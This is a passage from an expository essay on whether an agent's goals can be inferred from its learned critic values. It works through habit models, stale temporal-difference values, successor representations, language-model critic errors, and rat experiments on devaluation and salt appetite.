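The claim about training is only partly true. Suppose an actor chooses between two bays with equal probability, and one gives a reward of 10 and the other 0. If the critic correctly estimates 5, the errors are +5 and −5. If it estimates 100, they are −90 and −100, and training discourages both choices. But it discourages the worse bay more, and because the two probabilities must add up to 1, the better bay's probability rises on average. In the standard rule for training an actor, the average push toward the better bay is proportional to the difference between the errors, which is 10 in both cases. The wrong estimate therefore makes learning noisier but doesn't change its average direction.

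This holds when training waits until the full reward has been received. But with temporal-difference learning, an inflated value for the corridor can train the robot to enter it.

The step from training to choice has a different weakness. The Crafter agent learned to make pickaxes, but its critic's output generally fell once it had them because the reward for making one had already arrived. Sripada gives better support for a link between value and choice. He notes that, after enough learning, methods that train an actor and methods that compare values often agree on the best actions. But agreement about actions in a familiar environment doesn't show that the critic's number for an object measures how hard the agent would work to get it.

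A commenter on Herd's post criticized the step to new situations, using heroin as the example. He wrote that heroin would greatly excite his reward system, but that it would be wrong to say he prefers it. He learned to avoid heroin from how his critic has responded over his life so far, and this avoidance generalizes in a way that contradicts how the critic would respond if he tried the drug. Someone who could study only his reward circuitry would therefore miss that he doesn't want heroin, a fact he thinks the actor stores.

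Herd replied that the critic is very much involved in the decision. A person considering heroin thinks of withdrawal and of stealing to pay for the next dose, and the critic gives those outcomes a very negative value. The decision reflects a rough sum of the good and bad parts. If the consequences didn't occur to the person, the critic's prediction that heroin would feel wonderful could lead the person to take it. Herd also expected an addict's new liking for the drug to appear in both the actor and the critic, probably in the critic first.

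The disagreement comes partly from using one word for several quantities. The intense response to a first dose of heroin would be a reward, and the critic would raise its estimates afterward. Before the first dose, the critic has only indirect evidence about heroin and may well assign a negative value to the whole prospect. If so, its current output would match the person's avoidance, and the example would count against inferring goals from future rewards but not against inferring them from the critic's current output. The example would support the commenter only if the critic assigned a high value to the full plan, including withdrawal, while the person still refused to carry it out, and nobody in the exchange had a measurement showing this.

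Heroin isn't a current goal for this person under the definition, because he wouldn't seek it by any route, though a few doses might change that.

The commenter also compared some of the critic's early signals to a trail of breadcrumbs. They evolved to lead people toward useful behavior, and people don't need to value the crumbs themselves for this to work. AI designers use similar signals when they give a robot a small reward for touching a parcel, because it would otherwise take too long to discover how to deliver parcels. The robot's critic may learn to value touching parcels, but the trained robot may still never go out of its way to touch one.

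### Habits with and without stored values

An agent's routine may also have no underlying value for an observer to infer. Habit researchers still disagree about this. On the value-based account, habits come from cached values that the agent learned from past rewards. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes an influential version by Daw and coworkers, in which the brain compares the uncertainty of its planner with that of its cached values and relies on whichever is more certain. It tends to rely on the planner early on, and on the cached values after long training, once they have settled. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* uses this account to explain why a smoker who has resolved to quit after a diagnosis of lung disease can still find a cigarette packet hard to resist.

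Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed instead that habits need no values. In their account, a habit system strengthens whatever action the agent takes in a situation, regardless of what follows or which system chose the action. If a goal-directed system keeps choosing an action for good reasons, the habit system will eventually produce it without relying on those reasons.

Zhang and colleagues used a simple equation of this value-free kind to track how strong a habit is:

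H ← H − dH + g(1 − H)

H is the strength of the habit, between 0 and 1, d is the rate at which it decays, and g is the rate at which it grows. The last term applies only when the person performs the behavior in its usual context. With g at 0.2 and d at 0.05, daily repetition raises H from 0 to 0.2, then to 0.35 and 0.46, and H eventually levels off at 0.8. The equation has no term for reward. Zhang and colleagues put motion sensors on the toothbrushes of people they had asked to brush twice a day, and the computed habit strength predicted later brushing better than the participants' own ratings of their habits.

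In a simulation by Miller and colleagues, action A earned a reward half the time and action B never did, until the reward rates switched after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed system soon learned that B was better. The habit system kept favoring A long after the switch, until the agent had been choosing B consistently. An observer who read the agent's values soon after the switch would correctly infer its current goal but predict its behavior badly.

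Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, found evidence for such a system in seven datasets with 594 people. Participants used right-or-wrong feedback to learn which of three keys went with each picture. When they had few pictures to remember, they avoided keys that had already proved wrong. When they had six, they no longer did so in four of the five datasets that tested six pictures. The best-fitting model combined working memory with a slow process that strengthened the link between a picture and the chosen key equally after right and wrong answers.

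By itself, the slow process would perform at chance. But when working memory picks the right key often enough, repetition makes the slow process pick it too, and the result looks much like learning from reward. Collins tested only one family of tasks, and she can't rule out a model with cached values as a third component.

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, identified a possible mechanism in mice that had learned to go left or right depending on the pitch of a sound. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, a part of the brain, rose when the mice moved, and rose less as the movement became more predictable. It didn't change significantly when the reward was larger or smaller than expected. Artificially stimulating its release made the mice more likely to repeat the same response to the same sound.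 The signal could teach them to seek rewards only in combination with the more familiar reward signal elsewhere in the striatum.

In defense of value, Sripada argues that a system's choices can depend on value even if it doesn't compare values when it acts, because reward shaped those choices during learning. He adds that value may also determine which system gets control. Suppose a planner rates option A at 12 and option B at 4, while a trained actor selects B. The outputs have no common scale, but the brain can still estimate which system is worth following from its past accuracy, speed and mental effort. Eder and Dignath (2019) take a similar view in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*. Their review found that making an outcome thoroughly undesirable substantially disrupted cue-triggered actions, while weaker changes did not.

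Morris and Cushman provide more direct evidence that people use cached values. In the task they adapted, people first choose between two options, each of which leads to its own colored screen 80% of the time and to the other option's screen 20% of the time. They then make a second choice on that screen, which can earn a reward. Suppose someone picks the left option, lands on the screen that usually follows the right one, and earns a reward. A planner would now favor the right option, because it usually leads to that screen, while an agent with cached values would favor the left, because choosing it was followed by a reward. People show a mixture of both patterns.

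Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, had offered another explanation: people select a whole sequence of actions and run through it automatically, as when tying a shoe. Someone who did this would repeat a winning sequence without a cached value for each step. Morris and Cushman replaced the win-or-no-win outcome with scores from −5 to 5. According to their simulations, this should stop such sequences from producing the same pattern of choices as cached values. The pattern remained, and people also showed signs of using sequences. Morris and Cushman leave open whether the choices they attribute to cached values are habits in the ordinary sense.

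People probably do both, then, and Sripada's point about learning is compatible with most of the value-free findings. For inferring goals, though, how a routine formed matters less than what the agent would do if the route changed. A cached value may predict that the robot will turn toward bay 3 again, and a value-free habit may produce the same turn after every relevant value has fallen to zero, but neither is enough to make the robot look for another corridor.

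An observer can also mistake a routine for a value. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* shows that researchers may classify a neuron as encoding the value of an action when it encodes only the probability of choosing that action, even in a learner that never computes action values. A probe on the warehouse robot could fail in the same way. If the actor turns toward bay 3 with 95% probability, the probe may find a strong signal in its activations whether or not the robot would take a detour to get there.

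## When a learned value is stale

Even if an agent plans with its critic, the critic's values may describe conditions that no longer hold. The value of 10 for bay 3 was right while the trucks stopped there. It became wrong when the trucks moved, although the critic had not changed.

### What makes a value stale

The true value of a situation depends on the rewards, the transitions (which situation follows from each action), the agent's policy, and its internal state, such as hunger or battery charge. A cached value is stale if it was right for an earlier combination of these factors, but the true value has since changed and the critic has not yet fully updated the cached value.

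A value can be old without being stale. Suppose bay 5 is as far from the shelf as bay 3, and a delivery there also earns 10. A robot that switches from bay 3 to bay 5 still collects a discounted reward of 8.1 from the shelf onward, so the critic's old value for the shelf is correct, while its old values for both bays are wrong. Whether a critic is out of date therefore depends on which situation it is evaluating.

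The new truck schedule changed where the robot could earn a reward. Sargent, Barry and colleagues (2022), in *Temporally Extended Successor Representations*, made a similar change in three small grid worlds. Their agents had 10,000 episodes to learn a route to a reward that avoided squares of lava. The researchers then moved the reward to another site. Agents that used Q-learning kept heading for the old site for many episodes, which made them less likely to find the new one.

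A change in transitions can make values stale even if every reward stays the same. If builders close the usual corridor and the trip from the shelf to the door now takes five steps instead of two, a delivery still earns 10, but the shelf's true value drops from 8.1 to 5.9. In a world model, this changes only one connection. But cached values have long-term consequences built into them, as *Predictive representations* explains, so the agent has to relearn the value of every situation that used to lead through the corridor.

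Further training changes the actor's policy, but a critic saved beforehand stays the same. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) contrasts the critic with a reward model, a network that scores finished answers. The reward model stays fixed during training, but the critic has to be updated as the actor changes. Suppose a language model solves 30% of a set of problems when its developers save the critic, and 60% after another month of training. The saved critic's average output on those problems will still be about 0.3.

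A more capable critic wouldn't solve this by itself. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that even GPT-5 poorly predicted an 8-billion-parameter model's chance of success when given too little information about that model. They therefore included the actor's size and recent average reward in their own critic's prompt.

An internal state can make a value stale if the critic doesn't receive it as an input. The Crafter critic received the agent's thirst, and its value for water rose as the agent got thirstier. Suppose instead that the warehouse critic receives only camera images, and that the battery was always well charged during training. With the battery nearly empty, the robot would stop before it reached any bay, so the shelf's true value is close to 0, but the critic still outputs 8.1. Once the robot is charged, 8.1 is right again without any learning.

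### How long a vanished reward lingers

Suppose an agent always passes through situations A, B and C in that order and earns a reward of 1 for its action at C. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the critic's values settle at 0.81 for A, 0.9 for B and 1 for C. Then the reward drops to 0. Until the agent makes another pass, the critic's value for A stays at 0.81. A planner that uses the new reward adds up the discounted rewards it predicts for the three steps and gets 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 0, or 0.

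Without information about the missing reward, the planner would also compute 0.81. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, 2011) describes a planner that can revise its values as soon as its estimates of rewards and transitions fit the new conditions. The paper also notes that verbal instructions can improve a person's planning without changing the cached values.

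The critic's values change only as the agent makes unrewarded passes. With a learning rate α of 0.1, and with the temporal-difference rule applied to A, B and C in the order of the visit, they fall as follows:

| Passes without reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
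| 40 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The delay grows with distance because the rule compares each value with the next value, and only C's update includes the missing reward. On the first pass, A's value of 0.81 is exactly 0.9 times B's value, so the error at A is 0 and A's value doesn't change. B's value starts to fall on the second pass and A's on the third. From then on, the updates to A and B each use a next value that is still falling.

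C loses half its value after 7 passes, B after 17 and A after 27. Each step of distance adds about ten passes, or 1/α, so a situation twenty steps before C would need about 200 more passes than C. A higher learning rate shortens the delay but can't remove it. Even with α at 1, A keeps its full value for two passes and drops to 0 on the third. Sargent and colleagues used this maximum rate, and their Q-learning agents were still slow to change course.

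After ten passes, the order of the values has also reversed. A now has the highest value and C the lowest, so the critic's output falls as the agent approaches the place where the reward used to be. An observer who took a contrast readout between A and C now might infer that the agent wanted to stay away from C.

The length of the delay depends partly on the training method. If the designer applies the rule in reverse order after each pass, the change reaches A on the first pass, and A's value after ten passes is 0.72 instead of 0.75. If she trains the critic on the total reward that actually followed each situation, distance from the reward adds no delay, and A's value falls by a tenth on every pass, reaching 0.28 after ten. Shan and colleagues trained language-model critics this way.

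All of these methods work only if the agent makes the passes. Once the warehouse robot had switched to bay 5, a simple table of values would keep bay 3 at 10 indefinitely. An agent that adapts quickly can therefore keep stale values for longer than one that keeps making useless trips.

### The successor representation

Some agents store their expectations in a way that lets part of a value change immediately. The successor representation is a table of how often the agent expects to be in each situation later on, with later visits discounted, and the agent stores the rewards separately. It computes a value only when it needs one:

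V(s) = M(s, s₁)r(s₁) + M(s, s₂)r(s₂) + M(s, s₃)r(s₃) + …

Here M(s, s₁) is the expected discounted number of visits to s₁ by an agent that starts at s, and r(s₁) is the reward for acting in s₁. *Reward Bases* derives M from the value function. If r lists the rewards of all situations and T contains the probabilities of moving from each one to each other under the current policy, then

V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …)r = Mr

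The first expression adds up the reward now, the discounted reward one step later and so on. Taking r outside the bracket leaves a sum that contains only expected visits, which is M. (I is the identity matrix, which counts the present situation once.)

In the example with A, B and C, an agent at A expects one visit to A, a visit to B discounted to 0.9 and a visit to C discounted to 0.81. Only C has a reward, which is 1, so the value of A is 0.81. When the agent learns that C's reward is now 0, it changes one entry in r, and the computed value of A drops to 0 without the agent visiting A again.

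A change in transitions is harder to handle. Suppose C still earns 1, but B now leads to a dead end, and the agent learns this on trips that start at B. The entries of M for B begin to change, but those for A still predict a visit to C. The computed value of A remains 0.81 until the agent passes through A again. M is usually learned by temporal differences too, so it has delays like the one in the table above.

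A successor representation can also mislead after a reward moves, because it counts visits under the old policy. If the robot always drove from the shelf to bay 3, its expected visits to bay 5 are 0. When the reward moves to bay 5, the shelf's computed value drops to 0, although the robot could earn a discounted 8.1 by driving there. *Predictive representations* calls values computed this way "a good first guess", since the agent still has to update its policy.

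Sargent and colleagues found that agents with a successor representation changed their policies sharply within a small number of episodes after the reward moved. But an agent that has learned that the old site is worthless still has to find the new one. In the hardest grid world, the plain version still hadn't found the best route, on average, after 10,000 more episodes. A version that also learned how many times to repeat each action relearned about 3.5 times as fast there as the next fastest agent, probably because it covered more ground while searching.

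### Changed rewards and changed routes in people

People seem to store something like a successor representation. Momennejad and colleagues tested for one in 2017, and *Predictive representations* describes their experiment. Participants first learned two fixed sequences of states. One went from state 1 to state 3 to state 5, which earned $10, and the other went from state 2 to state 4 to state 6, which earned $1.

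Participants then relearned only the later part of each sequence, starting from states 3 and 4. In the reward condition, the researchers swapped the amounts, so state 5 earned $1 and state 6 earned $10. In the transition condition, they swapped the routes instead, so state 3 led to state 6 and state 4 led to state 5. Finally, participants chose between states 1 and 2, which they hadn't seen since the change.

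State 2 is now the better choice in both conditions. A person who relied on cached values would still prefer state 1 in both, because they had not visited it since the change. A planner would switch to state 2 in both. Someone with only a successor representation would switch after the rewards changed but not after the routes did, because they would still expect state 1 to lead to state 5, which still earned $10.

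Participants adjusted to both changes but did significantly better when the rewards had changed. Cached values alone can't explain why they adjusted at all, and a planner should cope equally well with both. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine planning with a successor representation.

People might instead be planners who learn new rewards faster than new routes. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment in which participants chose their own path. One condition raised the reward at a place that good players had learned to avoid. Fast learning of rewards should have helped, because only a reward had changed. But someone relying on a successor representation would adapt poorly, because it would contain few expected visits to that place. Participants did about as badly as after a change of route. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related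 contexts* uses a similar task with 130 low-risk drinkers, and its simulations still include a planner that learns rewards faster than transitions.

It is less clear how people would acquire such a representation. Researchers have often assumed that people use the one-step rule, but Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025) point out in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* that this assumption had gone largely untested. The alternatives include eligibility traces, which keep a fading record of recent situations so that one surprise can update several of them. With traces, the effects of a change would spread back along a route faster than in the table.

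The experiment shows why testing only one kind of change isn't enough to rule out stale values in an AI agent. If the agent uses a successor representation, its values could adjust at once when an engineer moves a reward but still be wrong the next time someone closes a corridor.

### Means that outlast their purpose

Byrnes once argued that brain algorithms contain no deep distinction between instrumental preferences (wanting something as a means) and final preferences (wanting it for its own sake). The computation would handle a highly valued thought the same way in either case. In January 2026 he deleted the passage, saying he now considered everything in it wrong, confused or redundant with the rest of the post. He didn't specify which of these applied to this claim, so it would be a mistake to cite it as his current view.

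An ordinary critic's update rule stores only a total, whether or not brains do the same. With a discount factor of 0.9, a value of 8.1 could therefore come from an immediate reward of 8.1 or from a reward of 10 two steps away.

Suppose the robot needs an access card to open bay 3 and picks one up from a desk two steps before the door. The critic learns a value of 8.1 for having the card at the desk. When the company closes bay 3 for good, the card is no longer useful, but its learned value doesn't change right away. If the robot keeps making the trip, the card's value falls later than the door's, just as A's value fell later than C's, so for a while the critic gives a higher value to the card than to the door it was needed for. If the robot stops making the trip, the card's value may stay at 8.1.

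The card's value can also stay the same no matter how many trips the robot makes. Suppose bay 3 stays open and the company removes the lock. Being in the corridor is worth 9 with the card and 7.3 without it, because without it the robot goes back to the desk, which takes two extra steps. Both values are still correct after the lock is gone if the robot always goes back. A contrast readout gives the card a value of 1.7 even though the card does nothing. Neither value is stale, because each correctly predicts what this robot will earn under its own policy. The robot would have to try the door without the card to discover that it opens.

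Byrnes's proposal to learn a separate value for each part of the reward would help only a little here. The engineer could tell that the card's value came from the reward for deliveries rather than, say, a reward for tidiness, but couldn't tell whether deliveries still depended on the card.

In a brain-like AGI, knowing about the change might not be enough either. Byrnes writes that its world model could contain information that contradicts its thought assessors. The assessments would not correct themselves automatically, and they would still determine which plans the AGI carried out. He gives the example of cocaine, which he has never taken. He is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, but imagining it leaves him mostly indifferent, and he suggests that reading about the drug hardly updates the relevant assessors. Similarly, an AGI that had read about the removal of the lock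 might keep rating plans that involve the card more highly, at least until it considered in detail what would happen at the door.

### Poor estimates and wrong generalizations

A critic can be wrong without being stale. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested the critic of a 7-billion-parameter language model while PPO was training the model on competition mathematics. They had the model write 256 continuations of each partial solution and took the share that reached the right answer as the true value. The proportion of the critic's outputs within 0.05 of that value rose during training, but only to about 65%. Some errors were large, with the critic rating hopeless solutions as promising or promising ones as hopeless.

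The researchers also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, it did so only slightly more often than the 20% expected by chance. Many steps barely affect the chance of success, so some of the five must have been nearly tied, but ties can't be the whole explanation, because averaging the outcomes of a handful of fresh continuations identified the best step with high accuracy.

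A standard check had not detected this. The critics' explained variance, which measures how much of the variation in outcomes they predict, was between 0.7 and 0.9, where 1 is perfect. A critic can probably score well on this measure by separating easy problems from hard ones, even if it cannot compare two steps in the same solution. Someone using the critic to infer which of two actions a model favors would need that comparison.

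The actor was changing throughout these tests, so part of the error may have been staleness. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed that possibility by freezing the actor, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and training a critic on answers the actor had already written. On partial solutions the critic hadn't seen, its average error was 0.161, compared with 0.164 for using the model's average reward on the whole problem as the estimate. The reference values came from only 20 continuations each, so chance contributed to both figures. But a method that grouped the model's attempts by the numbers appearing in them reduced the error to 0.136, so chance doesn't explain all of the critic's error.

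Shan and colleagues also froze the actor and trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The larger critics were not reliably more accurate, and results varied sharply with the random seed. The researchers suspect that a single pass through a network doesn't allow enough computation to work out a value. A critic that reasoned in writing before giving a score from 0 to 10 did better. *Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) attributes part of the problem to a mismatch between the critic's internal representation and how the actor uses earlier text. Both explanations suggest that critics could be improved, and neither involves staleness.

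A critic can also be accurate in the situations it learned from and wrong in new ones. Suppose bay 3 had the only green door in the robot's warehouse, and the company then moves the robot to a building with a green fire exit. If the critic assigns the exit a value of 10, it has generalized wrongly. That value was never correct under any schedule, so it can't be stale. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect a milder failure of this kind in their own critic, whose errors grew toward the end of solutions. They suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memorization, while later steps are more varied.

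An engineer can distinguish a stale value from one that was always wrong by running the agent many times from the same situation, under both the present conditions and those in which the critic learned. Suppose a saved critic gives a partial solution a value of 0.30. She has the old and new actors each write 256 continuations. If the old actor succeeds 77 times, or 30%, and the new one 154 times, or 60%, the value was right and is now stale. If the old actor also succeeds 154 times, the critic was wrong from the start. The standard error of each success rate is at most about 0.03, so chance is very unlikely to produce a gap this large.

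If the value was wrong from the start, she still has to tell poor estimation apart from wrong generalization. She can check the critic in situations close to those it trained on, where large errors would indicate poor estimation. If the critic is accurate there and fails only in the new building, it has probably generalized from the wrong feature. Repainting the fire exit would test this, since a drop in its value from 10 to 0 would show that the critic had been responding to the color.

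Often a value will be both badly estimated and stale. The total error is then a sum:

V̂ − V_now = (V̂ − V_then) + (V_then − V_now)

V̂ is the critic's output, V_then is the true value under the earlier conditions, and V_now is the true value today. If the critic gave bay 3 a value of 8 when deliveries there were worth 10, and they are now worth 0, the total error (V̂ − V_now) is 8. This is the sum of an estimation error (V̂ − V_then) of −2 and a stale part (V_then − V_now) of 10.

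This calculation needs a copy of the critic from just before the change. After ten unrewarded passes, the critic's value for A was 0.75, which matches neither the old true value of 0.81 nor the new one of 0. Someone who saw only the 0.75 might mistake it for a slightly inaccurate estimate of the old value. A series of saved copies would show the value falling steadily from 0.81 toward 0 after the reward was removed, whereas there is no reason to expect an ordinary estimation error to start drifting at that moment.

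## Readouts that are too high and readouts that are too low

A stale value may still predict what the agent will do, even though it misestimates reward. Suppose nobody has sent the robot the new schedule and it still takes detours to reach bay 3. The critic's value of 10 for that bay is then far too high as an estimate of reward, but it is accurate as evidence of the robot's current goal.

### The standard for "too high" and "too low"

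For inferring goals, a readout is too high if the agent would now work less for the outcome than the number implies, and too low if it would work more. This doesn't depend on the reward that the designers now intend. An engineer who judged the readout against that reward would call the 10 too high, and might then assume that the robot had given up on bay 3 although it was still going there every day.

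Critic outputs and effort have no common unit, so she needs a benchmark. Suppose the robot also returns empty crates to a depot, the critic gives this a value of 6, and nothing about the crates has changed. A value of 10 for bay 3 implies the robot would choose bay 3 over the depot if both were equally close. If it chooses the depot instead, the readout for bay 3 is too high relative to the depot's.

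Whether an outdated value misleads her depends on what selects the robot's actions. If the critic does, as in Q-learning or in a planner that stops searching at the door, the old value still predicts well where the robot will go. The Q-learning agents of Sargent and colleagues kept heading for a site that no longer had a reward, so their badly outdated values matched their behavior. But if the robot is controlled by a planner with the new schedule, or by an actor that no longer uses the critic, the same value of 10 can be badly wrong.

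A critic that predicts reward correctly can also mislead her, as would a probe trained on the new rewards. If she retrains only the critic, so that it correctly gives bay 3 a value of 0, an actor that has learned to reach the bay through any open corridor will keep going there. The readout will then be too low, because the robot still has the goal of reaching bay 3.

### When a goal ends before its value falls

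A readout becomes too high when an agent drops a goal but the critic's value for it doesn't fall. For this to happen at bay 3, the critic must have learned its high value while the bay still gave reward. The planner must then receive the new schedule and search far enough ahead to include the handover, and the critic must not take the schedule as an input. Finally, nothing may retrain the critic afterward. Ordinary experience won't retrain it once the robot has stopped going to the bay.

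The agent's own planner might change its cached values, though. In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, Dayan and Berridge (2014) mention that a planner might train cached values during rest and sleep or while the animal is acting. A robot could do the same by imagining deliveries to bay 3 and applying the temporal-difference rule to the imagined rewards. With α at 0.5, five imagined handovers would lower the door's value from 10 to about 0.3. *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* (2022) suggests that dopamine may carry a mixture of the planner's errors and the critic's, which would let the planner's knowledge change cached values in the brain. An engineer who finds a high value therefore needs to know whether the agent's planner can update its cached values.

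Most of the evidence that values can persist after pursuit stops comes from studies of brains, where researchers can't query a critic directly. Neuroscientists often measure the dopamine response to an unexpected cue instead. No reward arrives at that moment, so the temporal-difference error comes almost entirely from the value of the cue.

Hollon (2015), in *Mesolimbic dopamine transmission during decisions involving cost-benefit tradeoffs*, compared this signal with the choices of rats that had to weigh rewards against costs. The two rankings were significantly reversed, with cues for the more valuable reward evoking more dopamine even when the rats preferred the less valuable one. This mismatch does not necessarily mean that the value was stale, since the signal may have left out part of the cost from the start. Hollon also found that when two options were available at once, the dopamine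 response reflected the value of the one the rat chose. He concludes that other parts of the brain had already made the choice. A readout taken at that moment would partly record the decision an observer was trying to predict.

Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, studied what happens when a reward loses its value. They trained hungry rats to expect a food pellet after a five-second tone, then let them eat as much as they liked for half an hour. In rats that had filled up on the same pellets, the dopamine response to the tone was already smaller the first time they heard it again, before another pellet had followed it. The signal therefore wasn't stale at first, but it returned to its old level after the tone and a pellet had been paired twice. The response to a surprise pellet didn't fall.

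The same meals made a separate group of eight rats press a lever for pellets less often on average, even though these rats also received pellets during the test. If the two groups were alike, the dopamine signal recovered while the rats' interest in the food remained low, so a readout from that signal would have been too high. This comparison is indirect, however, because Robke and colleagues didn't measure lever pressing and dopamine in the same animals.

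An observer's findings also depend on which part of the brain she examines. In *Neural substrates of parallel devaluation-sensitive and devaluation-insensitive Pavlovian learning in humans* (2023), Pool, Pauli and colleagues taught 29 people that certain images predicted a sweet or a salty snack on the left or right of a screen. The participants then ate one of the snacks until they liked it less. Their pupils responded less to the images for that snack. Activity also adjusted in a region that includes the ventral striatum, where it had tracked reward prediction errors during learning.

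The researchers found no reliable adjustment in two other regions that had tracked the same errors. In one of them, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the estimated effect was larger than in the ventral striatum but much more variable, so this region may have adjusted as well. The participants also kept looking toward the side where the unwanted snack would appear, so they were still predicting its location correctly. A probe that had learned to detect this prediction could give a strong readout even though the snack was unwanted.

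Sometimes a cue keeps driving effort after its outcome has become worthless. A high cached value is then accurate as a prediction of effort. Dayan and Berridge suggest another possible explanation, which doesn't involve cached values. After long training, the brain may represent the expected reward more vaguely, as tasty food instead of watermelon. Someone who has since fallen ill after eating watermelon might still respond eagerly to the cue until the first bite. A readout labeled "watermelon" would then correctly indicate the strength of the person's motivation but misidentify the reward they expect.

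### A new appetite for salt

The clearest evidence for the opposite error comes from rats that suddenly needed salt. Laboratory rats get plenty of sodium in their food, so researchers can create a need the animals have never had. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, fitted 12 rats with tubes that delivered liquid into their mouths. Whenever one metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, the rat received a squirt of 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall came before sugar water, and a third lever predicted nothing. The liquid arrived no matter what the rat did.

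The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall. After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats overnight with two drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium. The next day they presented the levers again, but without any liquid.

The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared. They sniffed, grasped and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and continued to ignore the third one, so the injections hadn't made them more interested in levers generally. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that earlier experience with the sugar lever may have helped the rats treat a piece of metal as attractive, but that wouldn't explain why their behavior changed only toward the salt lever.

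Until then, the rats had only known the strong salt solution as disgusting. When the researchers gave it to them again later that day, they responded mostly with the licking movements that sugar normally produces. That night they drank about 21 ml of a weaker salt solution, compared with less than 3 ml before the injections. Several days later, with their sodium back to normal, they were much less attracted to the salt lever, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution since the day of the test. Their latest experiences with it had been pleasant, so learning from those alone should have made the lever more attractive. This suggests that the change in bodily state caused the decline.

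Dayan and Berridge note that a cached value for the salt lever would have stayed negative in the depleted rats, because every experience that contributed to it had been unpleasant. Someone who relied on that value would have expected the rats to back away from the lever, and couldn't have told from the value which need would change it. If a cue for salt and a cue for an electric shock both had a value of −3, the two cues would look the same until the rat ran short of sodium. Dayan and Berridge argue that the rats must have stored that the lever predicted saltiness, separately from how bad the salt had been.

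The negative value is an inference from the learning rule, since nobody recorded a critic in these rats. Related recordings suggest that only some brain signals would have shown the new appetite. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (van Swieten and Bogacz, 2020) describes an experiment by Cone and colleagues in which rats learned a cue for salt while their sodium was normal. When the rats were later tested in a depleted state, dopamine rose in response to the salt but not to the cue. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) reports a different result in the ventral pallidum. Neurons there that had responded weakly to a salt cue fired at least as strongly to it as to a sugar cue once the rats were depleted, before the rats had tasted salt again.

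Dopamine may not be necessary for this appetite. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) found that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, had no effect on salt appetite. However, dopamine neurons did respond differently to the taste of salt depending on the animal's sodium level.

The rats' attraction to the lever isn't quite a current goal, because they responded directly to the cue and their nibbling did nothing to bring salt. To establish a goal, the rats would need to work for salt by an unfamiliar route, and older experiments on this had mixed results. Robinson and Berridge cite studies in which newly depleted rats didn't work for salt until they had tasted it again. In other studies, depleted rats returned to places where they had encountered salt, or pressed more on a lever that had come with it. The evidence that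 a cached value can miss a sudden change in conduct is therefore stronger than the evidence that it can miss a new goal.

Asking the agent about its goals might not help either. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) writes that people who are short of sodium for the first time sometimes report feeling slightly ill without craving salt. The craving can become intense once they come across salt or something they associate with it.

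### A factor for the state of the body

Zhang and colleagues proposed a formula for changes of this kind. It keeps the learned value as it is and adjusts the reward part by a factor κ (kappa), which is always positive and depends on the state of the body:

Ṽ(s) = κr + γV(s′)  or  Ṽ(s) = (r + log κ) + γV(s′)

Ṽ(s) is the current motivational pull of a cue, r is the reward the animal has learned to associate with the cue, and V(s′) is the ordinary value of the next state. When κ is 1, both versions reduce to the ordinary value. Hunger raises κ for food cues and a full stomach lowers it. Other appetites have their own κ.

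In the simulations, a cue for something pleasant has a learned value of about 1.25, and a cue for strong salt has a value of about −1.25. Suppose nothing follows the outcome, so that V(s′) is 0, and sodium depletion raises κ for salt to 5. Multiplying the salt cue's value by κ gives −6.25, which would make the cue even more repulsive. Adding the natural logarithm of κ, about 1.61, instead gives 0.36, so the rat would approach. With addition, κ would have to be about 12 for the salt cue to become as attractive as the pleasant one.

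Multiplying by a negative number would also reverse the sign, but it would put related outcomes in the wrong order. If three salt solutions had values of −1, −2 and −3, multiplying by −1 would give 1, 2 and 3, so the most disgusting solution would have the highest value. Adding 4 gives 3, 2 and 1, which keeps the mildest solution ranked highest. Zhang and colleagues therefore use multiplication when a reward becomes more or less attractive and addition when it changes from bad to good or the reverse.

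This is a reasonable description, but choosing between the two versions requires already knowing whether the sign has changed. The model also provides no independent way to measure κ. An observer couldn't use the model to correct a readout for a need that the agent had never had before, which is when she would most want a correction. Zhang and colleagues call the model an incremental step and list how each state selects its own cues as an unsolved problem.

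The model by van Swieten and Bogacz avoids the need for two versions by having the animal learn V, an estimate of how much of a resource the cue predicts. The animal then multiplies V by its motivation m, which is the desired level of that resource minus the current level. If V is 0.5, a rat slightly above its ideal sodium level, with m at −0.2, gives the cue a value of −0.1. If its sodium then falls until m is 2, the value becomes 1 without any new learning.

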